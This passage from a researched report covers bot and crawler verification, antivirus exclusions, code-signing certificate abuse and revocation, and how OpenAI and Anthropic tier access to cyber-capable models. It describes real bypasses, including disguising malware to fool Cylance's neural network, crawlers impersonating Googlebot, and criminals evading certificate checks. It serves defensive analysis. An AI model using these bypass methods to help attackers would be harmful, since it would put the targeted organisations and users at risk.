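The older method uses the domain-name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. The website looks up the name registered for the visitor's address and checks whether it belongs to, say, Google. It then looks up that name to confirm that it points back to the same address. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an address can register any name for it, but only Google can set which addresses its names point to.

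The other way is to compare the address with a list the operator publishes. These lists change, so websites have to keep downloading them. PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (2026) reports that Google began updating its lists daily instead of weekly in March 2025, to give impostors less time to exploit an outdated copy. In August 2026 Apple added 4,656 addresses to its list without announcing it. Websites still using the previous version were missing two thirds of the addresses and could have blocked Apple's real crawler.

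Some websites check only which company's network a visitor is using. This check is weak when the real crawler runs in a public cloud, where anyone can rent a computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User runs in Microsoft's cloud, and HUMAN Security found that nearly all of the crawler's impostors did too. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* also identified fakes by network, so it would have missed any that shared a cloud with the real crawler. Its 0.4% figure for Googlebot and similarly low figures for AI crawlers may be too low for this reason too.

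Failing an address check doesn't prove that a visitor is an impostor. On Forrester's site, 24 of the 36 requests in the name of Perplexity's crawler came from addresses outside its published list, but Perplexity is known to have used unlisted addresses itself. Sixteen requests in the name of Common Crawl, which collects web pages for researchers and AI developers, came from addresses with no DNS name. Forrester recorded them as unverifiable until he traced each address to cheap rented servers.

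Checking where a visit came from can also show that a suspicious-looking visitor is genuine. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that gave each crawler slightly different facts, then asked chatbots about the sites. Three chatbots not made by Google (Grok, Perplexity and Qwen) repeated facts given only to visitors that identified themselves as Googlebot. The chatbots' own crawlers might have been posing as Googlebot, but the visits had come from Google's network. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were getting the facts from Google's search results. A website that admits the real Googlebot may therefore also be supplying content to companies whose crawlers it would have blocked.

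### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, a scheme Cloudflare introduced in May 2025, lets bots and AI agents prove their identity with a signature, much as software publishers do. The operator signs each request with its private key, so websites don't have to identify it by its IP address. This suits AI agents that run on a customer's own computer or share a cloud with thousands of other programs.

OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, which browses the web on a user's behalf. HUMAN Security notes that impostors cannot fake these signatures the way they fake crawler names. In October 2025 Cloudflare published a format for registries of signing bots, and in March 2026 Google mentioned an experimental version of the scheme, Web Bot Auth, in its documentation for a new agent. But Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard, and *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for how websites could charge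 AI companies for access, lists it as a draft.

PPC Land describes adoption among AI companies as limited. The closest figure is from DataDome, which reported in early 2026 that 80% of AI agents did not properly use any method of identification that a website could verify. The other 20% includes agents that rely on published addresses or DNS, so the share that sign their requests must be lower, perhaps much lower. DataDome counted agents rather than visits, so the share of traffic that is signed could be much higher if a few of the busiest agents sign their requests.

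A signed web request raises the same questions as signed software, including whether someone has stolen the key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent's identity, so a website that wants to admit only AI agents cannot rely on the signature. A genuine agent can also do harm if its user asks it to. DataDome reports cases in which attackers used the systems of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta to attack or probe websites. If those requests came from the companies' real systems, they would have passed any identity check.

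### Kaseya

A company can verify every visitor correctly and still be harmed if one of its exceptions is too broad. Kaseya's VSA software lets IT service companies manage their customers' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021, criminals working with the REvil ransomware gang exploited a flaw in VSA to send a malicious update. LevelBlue's *Diving Deeper Into the Kaseya VSA Attack* estimates that the attack affected roughly 60 service companies and 1,500 of their customers.

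Antivirus programs let the first part of the malware through because Kaseya required customers to exclude its folders from scanning, including the working folder where VSA put updates, according to Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021). Kaseya probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since management software is always saving and running new files, which looks a lot like malware. But the exclusion also covered files that Kaseya had not written.

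Attackers could easily have learned of the exclusion. *Kaseya VSA Supply-Chain Ransomware Attack* (itman, 2021), a security forum discussion, linked to a help page where Kaseya told customers to exempt all its programs and files. Many of the 1,500 businesses may have known less about the exclusion than the attackers did, since these businesses paid a service company to handle such settings.

Kaseya also knew about the flaw. TechRadar's *Kaseya ransomware attack was apparently coded to avoid Russia* reports that Dutch researchers privately told Kaseya about seven VSA flaws in April 2021, and that Kaseya had fixed four of them by the end of May. REvil exploited one of the other three. For at least two months, Kaseya knew that VSA had unfixed flaws while its customers' antivirus programs were ignoring VSA's folders on Kaseya's advice. That would have been a good time to review the exclusion,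 but neither Sophos nor TechRadar mentions anyone doing so or says when the exclusion ended.

The exclusion could help the attackers only against checks that applied it. Sophos reports that several companies' products detected the attack. Its own anti-ransomware feature watches for file encryption and ignores folder exclusions, so it would have blocked the encryption anywhere on a protected drive. Sophos was advertising its product here, but the reasoning is sound.

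It is unclear how much of the damage the exclusion caused, because the malicious update also tried to switch off Microsoft Defender and the malware carried a valid signature in the name of a transport company. Some victims might have lost their files even if the antivirus program had been scanning the folder.

### Microsoft Exchange

Kaseya's customers were following an outside supplier's advice, but the advice for Exchange, Microsoft's mail server software, came from the company that also makes Windows and Defender. Microsoft's *Anti-Virus Software in the Operating System on Exchange Servers*, written for the 2013 version, warned that a badly configured antivirus program could cause problems in Exchange, so Microsoft published lists of folders, programs and file types for customers to exclude from scans.

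Security companies passed on Microsoft's advice about exclusions. SonicWall's *Interoperability with Microsoft Exchange Servers* explains that SentinelOne, whose technology SonicWall uses in one of its products, had based its recommended exclusions on Microsoft's. An administrator who consulted both Microsoft and SentinelOne would have found that they agreed, and might have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

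Microsoft withdrew part of the advice in February 2023. Its *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* (2023) told customers to stop excluding two folders and two programs from scans. These exclusions could hide web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a web server) and similar backdoors, which the Exchange team called "the most common security issues". The team had checked that removing the exclusions did not affect the speed or stability of Exchange 2019 with Defender. It believed the same was true of Exchange 2016 and 2013, and told customers to restore the exclusions if anything went wrong.

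The announcement warns that keeping the exclusions "may prevent detections", but it gives no example of an attack that succeeded because of them. It also doesn't state when they stopped being necessary. They may have been useless for years, because an unneeded exclusion causes no visible problem and so nobody has a reason to test it.

When Microsoft changed its recommendation, it could not remove the exclusions that customers had already set up in other companies' products. SonicWall tells its customers that existing exclusions will stay in place until the customer deletes them. A server whose administrator never read the announcement may still have those exclusions.

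### Cylance

Administrators can find exclusions like these in their settings, but in 2019 researchers found an antivirus product with a built-in exception that customers could not see.

Cylance, which belonged to BlackBerry, used a neural network to judge whether a file was malicious. Researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, noticed that the network strongly favoured anything resembling a certain video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had allowlisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), confirms that Cylance made unusual design choices so that its model could also work as an allowlist.

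The neural network treated certain features as signs that a file was safe, and other files could share those features, unlike the hashes in an allowlist. Skylight's researchers could make malware look enough like the game to pass as harmless, and the malware still worked. In a summary reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Skylight reported that this succeeded with all ten of the top malware programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. In Cylance's own tests, the success rate was 50%. The CERT Coordination Center considered the difference unimportant because an attacker would need little effort in either case.

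Loeb (2019) reported in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without telling Cylance first. Skylight withheld the name of the game, however, to give Cylance time to fix the problem before criminals could exploit it. Cylance sent its customers an automatic update on 21 July. The exception therefore lasted three days after outsiders made it public, though it is not clear how long it had existed before that. Customers could not have reviewed it themselves, and they had no setting they could change while they waited for the update.

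Cylance said the update had completely solved the problem by removing the features that were easiest to imitate and changing the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. CERT Coordination Center doubted this was enough, because researchers had fooled similar neural networks in other fields, such as facial recognition, and the remaining features could probably still be tampered with. It had not tested the updated product and said it knew of no public evidence on whether files were as easy to disguise as images. It advised customers to install the update but also to scan downloads and email with a separate product, which would not have the same bias toward the game.

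## Which safeguards reduced the abuse, and how much?

Researchers have measured revocation far better than any other safeguard against signed malware. The evidence for most of the others is expert opinion and individual cases.

### Revoking certificates

Suppose a criminal posing as a clothing company gets a certificate on 1 February and uses it to sign and timestamp malware on 10 March. If the CA finds out in June and revokes the certificate only from 1 June, the March file still passes Windows' check.

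The real clothing company never used the certificate, so the CA can backdate the revocation to 1 February without harming anyone. Researchers call this a hard revocation. If the attacker had stolen a real publisher's key instead, a hard revocation would also invalidate that publisher's programs.

Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) noticed that signatures on timestamped malware could stay valid after an ordinary revocation. They proposed hard revocations, which are dated to the start of the certificate's life or earlier. Hard revocations are now common. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malicious files, and found that certificate authorities had dated 941 of the revocations (69.5%) this way. Another 322 (23.78%) were dated too late to cover the earliest known abuse, which left 2,792 malicious files with valid signatures.

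When a CA identified the applicant as a fraud, it used a hard revocation about 96.5% of the time. Nearly all the late dates must therefore belong to certificates whose keys were stolen, or to those that CAs revoked for other or unstated reasons. In 2017, Kim and colleagues found late dates on 7 of 27 revoked certificates (about 26%), so there is no clear sign of improvement.

According to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-12 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2026), Microsoft complained that the rules lack clear guidance on when and how quickly a certificate authority should backdate a revocation, and said a proposal to fix this was nearly ready. By early September, the Forum had listed no such proposal among its posts on code signing.

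Late dates are a smaller problem than certificates that CAs never revoke. Zhao and colleagues found 11,797 publicly trusted certificates on malware, and CAs had revoked 2,072 of them, or 17.56%. The earlier study by Kim and colleagues found that CAs had revoked 27 of 111, or 24.32%.

This doesn't show that CAs got worse, because Kim and colleagues used a stricter definition of malware and a different source of files. Their sample had only 111 certificates, so chance alone could have moved their figure by about eight percentage points in either direction. In the newer study, the revoked certificates are concentrated among those issued after 2019, so CAs may have improved in recent years while many older certificates kept the average revocation rate low.

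In the newer study, 91,346 (40%) of the 228,206 malware files with signatures from public CAs still passed Windows' check when the researchers wrote their paper. Nearly as many failed even though their certificates had not been revoked, probably because many had no timestamp and their certificates had since expired.

CAs were also slow to revoke abused certificates. Kim and colleagues estimated in 2017 that only 4% were revoked within a day of first signing malware, and only 20% after 5.6 years. *Code Signing*, a summary of later research, gives an average of 171 days between the discovery of signed malware and the revocation. A CA could take that long without breaking the 24-hour rule, because the 24 hours start when the CA obtains evidence, and antivirus companies had no standard way to pass it on. Even prompt revocation did not always work. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues,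 2018) reported that some computers kept trusting revoked certificates because they never received the revocation information.

### Certificates that nobody can revoke

Zhao and colleagues found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates on malware (38.96%) met the conditions under which a CA can no longer revoke them. They call these "ghost certificates".

The problem comes from how CAs announce revocations. A CA issues its customers' certificates from its own certificate, called an intermediate. It publishes revocations in a signed list, or in signed answers to individual queries, so that nobody can fake them. By default, Windows accepts only revocations signed by the intermediate that issued the abused certificate. Once that intermediate expires, the CA can no longer sign a revocation that Windows will accept, but the malware's signature stays valid because it is timestamped. Some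 CAs also follow a European standard that requires them to destroy the keys of expired intermediates.

Expired intermediates accounted for 3,545 of the cases. CAs going out of business affected 411 certificates, some of which also had an expired intermediate. A large CA confirmed to the researchers that, for this reason, it could not revoke certificates they had reported.

One of these certificates, issued in 2016, was first used to sign more than 60 harmless files. It was then used to sign malware, including a file linked to the hacking group APT27 that was signed shortly before the certificate expired. Windows blocks that file but still allows other malware signed with the same certificate.

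Negligence by CAs seems partly to blame, although the researchers blame only the design of the system. Excluding the 3,789 ghost certificates, CAs had revoked only 2,072 of the remaining 8,008, or about 26%. CAs could also have revoked many of the ghosts while the intermediate certificates were valid, if someone had reported the abuse in time. The number of ghosts will keep growing as more intermediates expire, unless Microsoft changes Windows to accept revocations signed with a separate key, as the researchers recommend.

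### What revocation costs criminals

Leaked messages from the Black Basta ransomware gang show how revocation affected one group of certificate buyers. *Code-signing certificate abuse in the Black Basta chat leaks* (Walton, 2025) analysed chats from September 2023 to September 2024. The gang paid about $4,000 for each certificate. One of its leaders thought a mass mailing of unsigned malware was not worth sending, and members worried about "spoiling" a certificate by using it too early.

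But the gang had prepared for revocations. When a member complained that a revocation had interrupted his work, the leader replied, "The new one is already there". Walton lists about 40 certificates from the chats, numbered as high as 101. If there really were about 100, they would have cost around $400,000 at the price the gang quoted. Revocation made the gang spend money and take some care over what it signed, but does not seem to have delayed the attacks for long.

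Certificate authorities (CAs) sometimes revoke only some of a criminal's certificates, so the criminal can use the others instead of getting replacements. Zhao and colleagues found 315 groups of related certificates in which CAs had revoked some that signed malware but left others active.

A CA may also hesitate because it has to decide quickly whether a customer's program is malicious. At the March 2026 meeting, a representative of the CA Sectigo said CAs are not malware experts and the deadlines may leave too little time for outside analysis. Another participant suggested suspending a certificate as soon as a report arrives, then investigating before deciding whether to revoke it. Microsoft did not object in principle but wanted to see the detailed wording.

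### Keeping keys in hardware

Before June 2023, a publisher with an ordinary certificate could create its private key in software, which made the key easy to copy (Entrust, *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys*, 2022). The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-13* (2022) required publishers to create and store keys in certified tamper-resistant hardware, either their own or a cloud provider's, and required certificate authorities to verify that they did. The forum's *Ballot CSC-17* (2022) then set the starting date at 1 June 2023, to give everyone about a year to prepare.

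The rule could do little about keys already stored in software. Certificates could last 39 months at the time, so one issued the day before the rule took effect could be used until the end of August 2026. It also did nothing about old keys that had leaked, such as NVIDIA's.

At first sight, theft seems to have become less important. Kim and colleagues attributed 72 certificates to compromised keys and 27 to fraudulent applications, so theft accounted for 73% of the cases they could assign to either cause. In the newer study, the corresponding figures for malware are 238 and 298, which puts theft at 44%.

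But the hardware rule cannot explain most of this change. Most signatures in the newer study predate it, and Kozák and colleagues had already seen signs of a shift towards fraud in 2017. The two studies also classified certificates differently. Kim and colleagues looked for certificates that had signed both harmless software and malware, while Zhao and colleagues relied mainly on the CAs' stated reasons for revocation. Measuring the rule's effect would require applying the same method to certificates issued before and after it.

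So far, the only evidence that hardware has reduced theft is expert opinion. Speakers in a question-and-answer session said that hardware had made theft significantly harder and that theft was now relatively rare, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2025-10-17 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2025). Law enforcement and a researcher gave the guest presentations at that meeting, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2025-10-30 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2025). Walton also calls theft very rare and attributes this to hardware.

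These speakers see many cases, but they may miss more thefts than frauds. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, malware signed with stolen keys took much longer to detect, and the speakers associated theft with well-resourced attackers. They also gave a reason for the decline that is unrelated to hardware. A large criminal campaign constantly needs new certificates, and a gang can order them from a fraud specialist more reliably than it can steal them.

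Criminals who apply for their own certificates don't need to steal hardware. The speakers said these criminals paid people to receive the devices or used cloud services that don't ship one. Fox Tempest used such a cloud service.

CAs responded to fraudulent applications by adding checks, including video calls for some young companies. The speakers said this reduced abuse until criminals hired people to appear on camera. Some criminals also set up shell companies and waited, for example for three years, until the companies were old enough to avoid the extra checks. The speakers thought stricter checks still kept out less capable criminals, but they gave no figures.

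### The DigiCert break-in

In April 2026 attackers obtained certificates by taking over two DigiCert support computers, without stealing a customer's key or passing an identity check. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) describes how they contacted the support team and sent a malicious file disguised as a customer's screenshot. From the two computers, they could see the codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. Anyone with such a code and the matching order could collect the certificate.

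These were extended-validation certificates, so the customers had passed the strictest checks. One support computer's security software was set below DigiCert's standard. The other computer had no security software, and nobody noticed the intrusion there for almost two weeks.

DigiCert's response was close to the best that revocation can achieve. It revoked each certificate within 24 hours of discovering the problem and, according to SANS, a security training organisation, backdated the revocations to the day each certificate was issued. SecurityWeek reports that DigiCert had finished by 17 April, 15 days after the attack began. DigiCert linked 27 of the 60 revoked certificates to the attackers and revoked the other 33 as a precaution because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them.

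Outsiders reported 11 of those 27 certificates after seeing them on malware. DigiCert found the other 16 itself. It said it was "lucky" that a researcher had pursued the matter with its support team, because this helped it discover the second infected computer.

### Shorter certificates

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum lifetime of a code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days, starting on 1 March 2026. SSL.com, a certificate authority, says in its *Reminder* to customers that shorter lifetimes give criminals less time to exploit a compromised certificate.

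Shorter certificate lifetimes should help with stolen keys by giving thieves less time to sign new files. If theft is equally likely at any point in a certificate's life, a stolen 39-month certificate has on average about 19 and a half months left, and a 460-day one has about seven and a half. However, files signed and timestamped during those months remain valid after the certificate expires.

The change does much less to prevent fraud because, as Zhao and colleagues found, criminals already preferred one-year certificates. At the October 2025 meeting, one speaker said that about 95% of abused certificates were one-year certificates. The same speaker thought the new limit was partly harmful because it removed a warning sign, though a weak one.

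Another speaker expected the limit to help because criminals would have to keep up an impersonation for longer and pass the checks more often. That would mainly affect criminals who wanted to keep one identity for years. Fox Tempest still found customers for certificates that lasted only three days.

Short certificate lifetimes may be more useful for limiting the side effects of a hard revocation. Microsoft said in March 2026 that one certificate can sign millions of pieces of software. If a publisher gets a new certificate every year, a CA that revokes a stolen one from its first day invalidates roughly one year of legitimate programs instead of three. CAs might then be more willing to choose an early revocation date, although nobody has measured this.

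### Public logs

Website certificates appear in public logs, so anyone can see what a CA has issued, but code signing has no such system. Kim and colleagues noted in 2017 that there was no official list of code-signing certificates, or even of the organisations that can issue them.

A public log would help CAs recognise applicants who move from one CA to another. The speakers at the October 2025 meeting said that when one CA revokes a certificate, the others normally don't hear about it. A log could also help a company discover that someone had obtained a certificate in its name, if the company checked. The speakers thought a log would help overall, but warned against publishing applicants' personal email addresses.

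To reveal a stolen key, a log would have to include signed files as well as certificates, because the thief uses a certificate that the real publisher already has. Zhao and colleagues recommend such a log and point to Sigstore, an existing framework for recording signatures. With one, Bit9 might have noticed new signatures from a certificate it had retired six months earlier. But a thief would have no reason to log files voluntarily, so Windows would have to reject software that was missing from the log, which would cause trouble for old programs.

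No one has measured what logs would achieve for code signing, because the industry has not introduced them. The nearest evidence is how often outsiders find abuse when they can see it, as with the 11 certificates in the DigiCert case. Volunteers also maintain the Cert Graveyard, a public database of abused certificates. The DigiCert findings and the database both depend on someone finding the malware first. A log could expose a suspicious certificate earlier, but someone would still have to decide that it was suspicious.

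CAs have also had trouble sharing information about abusive customers. According to the October 2025 minutes, an earlier arrangement among CAs raised competition concerns because they might appear to be conspiring to blacklist customers. Speakers suggested sending the information through the police or a national cybersecurity team instead. In June 2026, Microsoft proposed a formal scheme for sharing such information with CAs, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-06-11 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2026). Participants were interested, but the scheme was still under discussion.

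### Scanning files despite their signatures

An antivirus program can inspect every file, signed or not. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when products trust signatures too much. They took five ransomware files that nearly all the products on VirusTotal detected and added signatures copied from other software, which were invalid because they didn't match the files. Even so, 34 products missed at least one of the ten resulting files, and the average detection rate fell by 20.7%.

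This experiment is the most direct measurement of the harm caused by trusting signatures too readily, but it is almost ten years old and used only five pieces of ransomware. It also tested invalid signatures, which a product could reject without scanning validly signed files any more closely. Two of the antivirus companies confirmed the problem, and one planned to fix it.

Scanning can take weeks to catch signed malware. Zhao and colleagues found an average delay of 50.83 days between signing and first detection, in a sample that excludes malware antivirus products never caught. Walton describes a fake Slack installer that only 4 of 68 products detected when he wrote about it, and says that completely undetected files are also fairly common.

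Walton recommends comparing the signer's name with what the program claims to be. The fake Slack installer carried Siafu Limited's signature, and a fake copy of Photoshop carried the signature of a maker of pizza and bread mixes. A security product can use the signature as evidence and still inspect the file. Walton does not report how many attacks this comparison would catch or how many false alarms it would cause. The comparison would not help when thieves use the real publisher's key.

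Microsoft may also have become less willing to give extended-validation certificates the automatic good reputation they had in 2017. In March 2026, its representative told the certificate authorities that the company valued these certificates for establishing identity, not for any preferential treatment by Defender.

Inspecting trusted software and certificates more closely also creates new risks. In spring 2026, Defender mistook genuine DigiCert root certificates, which many other certificates depend on, for malware and removed them from some Windows computers. DigiCert's *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026) says that Microsoft confirmed an error in its detection logic and released a correction.

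Some experts would prefer that customers upload each program to the CA or another company, which would scan it and sign it only if it seemed clean. The speakers at the October 2025 meeting thought this could help as one of several defences. They also said that criminals already design files to look harmless at the time of signing, and that CAs may not want to handle large amounts of malware. Microsoft signed malicious drivers even though its certification programme included a malware scan.

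### Allowing only approved programs

An organisation can also refuse to run anything it has not approved. NIST, CISA and Microsoft favour this for at least some uses, but none gives a figure for how much it reduces attacks.

An organisation's protection depends on what it approves. If it allows any program with a valid signature, all 91,346 malware files that still passed Windows' check could run. Approving only chosen publishers is much stricter, because few organisations would have a reason to approve a clothing company or a chiropractic practice as a software publisher.

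Zhao and colleagues linked 11,014 signatures on malware to either theft or fraud. About 36% came from certificates issued under false identities, and a list of approved publishers would block nearly all of these unless the criminal had impersonated a company on it. The other 64% came from stolen keys, and would get through only at organisations that trusted the publisher whose key was stolen. Approving individual files by hash would stop both kinds. The percentages may not apply to the much larger number of files that the researchers couldn't classify.

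The main difficulty with allowing only signed programs is deciding what to do about legitimate software that is unsigned. In older data from Symantec's customers, Kim and colleagues examined 25 million cases in which one program installed or downloaded another. Both programs were signed in only 11.8% of cases, and nearly 20 million different installed files were unsigned. An organisation that allowed only signed programs would have had to approve many others individually. Signing may well be more common now, but the figures give some idea of the work involved.

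A strict allowlist also makes whoever maintains it a target, as happened to Bit9. It doesn't stop an intruder who uses only approved tools, and it can be more useful than a blocklist only if someone keeps it up to date. Such upkeep can lapse, as when Microsoft failed to keep its driver blocklist current for almost three years. Signed requests from web bots would need similar upkeep, because a website still has to decide which signers to admit.

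The table separates researchers' measurements from experts' opinions. None of the measurements shows how much a safeguard reduced the total number of attacks.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What attackers did next | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Malware keeps a valid signature after discovery | Bought replacement certificates or used others that CAs had missed | Good measurements of coverage, which was 17.56% in the newer study; chats from one gang suggest higher costs and short interruptions |
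| Backdating revocation to the day of issue | Malware signed before the revocation date stays valid | Moved to new certificates | Measured: 69.5% of the revocations examined were hard, and 23.78% had a date that was too late |
| Hardware key storage | Thieves copy private keys | Applied for their own certificates, used cloud signing or, at DigiCert, collected other customers' certificates | Expert opinion that theft fell; the measured shift to fraud began before the rule |
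| Video identity checks | Applicants impersonate others | Hired people to appear on camera | Expert opinion of an early reduction that faded |
| 460-day limit on certificates | A stolen or fraudulent certificate stays usable for years | Mostly used one-year certificates already | Measurements suggest little effect on fraud; the effect on theft is unmeasured |
| Public logs | CAs and victims cannot see certificates issued elsewhere | Not yet known, as the industry has not introduced logs for code signing | Expert opinion only |
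| Scanning regardless of signature | Products trust a signature instead of inspecting the file | Made signed files look harmless | One small experiment from 2017, plus individual cases |
| Allowing only approved programs | Unknown malware runs unless a product recognises it | Broke into the supplier of the allowlist or used approved tools | Official recommendations and individual cases; no measured reduction |

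## How do AI companies decide who gets more capable models or lighter safeguards?

Approving a user is harder for an AI company than approving a program is for an organisation, because the organisation can examine the file first, while the AI company cannot know what the user will later ask for.

### From refusing requests to checking who asks

Finding flaws in software is a dual-use capability because it helps both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". A developer might send it to fix the flaws, but a thief who has copied someone else's code might send it to find a way in. If the model refuses such requests to avoid helping thieves, it also denies help to developers.

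Deciding who gets access mattered less when models were bad at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence the model could fully automate attacks, but was adding safeguards as a precaution. These included "trusted access", which meant checking who the user was.

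Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to confirm that a flaw is exploitable, and 990 are defenders and ten are criminals. Refusing everyone stops the criminals but also obstructs the defenders. If both groups word their requests the same way, reading the requests more carefully doesn't help, but information about who is asking might.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. Anthropic takes a similar view. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's generally available models as conservative and says they block most cybersecurity work. Ordinary users can still review code, fix known problems and look for flaws in their own source code.

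A company can give trusted users a version of its public model with lighter filters. Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is not, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A company can also train a separate model that refuses less, as OpenAI has done several times.

A company can also give customers a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product therefore gives customers no way to ask Mythos for an attack. It runs Mythos in the background to scan their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes.

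### Which defenders should come first?

Policy researchers proposed a general scheme in 2025 under the name "differential access", which means shaping access to AI so that defenders benefit more than attackers. They described three approaches, to suit increasingly dangerous capabilities:

- Promote access: make the model widely available and encourage defenders to adopt it.
- Manage access: check users and give different groups different permissions.
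- Deny by default: admit only a few carefully vetted defenders, for capabilities such as giving a small criminal group the hacking skills of a state.

To choose between them, a developer would grade its model on a scale used by the UK's AI Security Institute, from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall grade would be its highest in any area, so a model that scored 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another would be treated as a 5.

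The researchers also outlined three tiers for managed access. Large software and security companies would get nearly the full model. Smaller security firms and independent researchers would get part of it, enough to prove that a flaw is exploitable but not to plan a campaign against a particular target. Everyone else would have the standard safeguards.

A defender's priority would depend on its "maturity" and "criticality". Maturity covers how well the defender protects itself and whether it has the staff to use the model. Criticality is how much harm a successful attack on the defender would cause. Every applicant would need reasonable security, working oversight of its AI use, experience of resolving incidents, and no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations.

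Companies that are both critical and strong in security, such as makers of operating systems, are the easy cases. A water utility may be just as critical but have hardly any security staff, so it badly needs the help but is poorly placed to stop intruders from using its access. The researchers would still give such organisations priority, with extra support. Security researchers come next. They are less critical themselves, but they find flaws in software that many others use.

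### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and security teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. On 14 April, OpenAI said it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse finished software without the source code. At first, only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it.

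OpenAI wanted clear criteria and automated checks, and said it did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its current rules leave more room for judgment. The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity generally. It doesn't publish a score or a list of documents that would guarantee approval.

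Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is for work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a fix works. Red is for advanced testing and vulnerability research. Individuals can apply for Blue. Only organisations can apply for Red, although a few individuals have access as an exception.

The tiers differ greatly for the most sensitive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for Red users, responded to 95% of advanced requests in testing, which included requests for ways to bypass a login or gain higher privileges. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2% with Blue access. Blue approval therefore made almost no difference to these requests, but the figures don't show how much it helps with the defensive work it is meant for.

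Permissions also depend on the model. In one example published by OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out a request that an older Red model had refused. Blue users currently get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they need Red access to get fewer refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 models. Organisations with Red access need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November 2026. According to a report cited in TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), OpenAI rates the model "Critical", the level above "high", which is likely one reason for the extra approval.

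Even an approved user starts with the standard safeguards. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user then has to switch it on before making a request. This limits the lighter safeguards to work that needs them.

### Hardware keys and identity checks

Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reports that OpenAI required approved users to adopt phishing-resistant login from 1 June 2026. A phishing-resistant method, such as a physical security key, works only with the real website, whereas a user can be tricked into typing a password or a texted code into a fake one.

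Individuals now need a paid plan, a stricter account setting called Advanced Account Security and at least one physical security key. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. The secret inside the key must be impossible to copy or back up, so a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. The hardware rule for code-signing keys is also meant to prevent copying. When a user registers a security key, OpenAI checks signed information from the device to confirm which model of key it is.

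An individual can start the identity check only after completing these steps. Someone who later switches off the security setting, or no longer has a qualifying key, can lose access and must go through the identity check again. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the result.

OpenAI says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected and asked people to reapply. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected, how long the problem lasted, or whether any belonged to people who should have failed verification.

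### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much shorter list. According to its *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), in the week of 10 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a new model called Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix security flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals.

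Project Glasswing started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The 150 organizations added in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

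Anthropic seems to have chosen its partners largely for how critical they are. *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement also says that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate work. Neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built such safeguards at the time.

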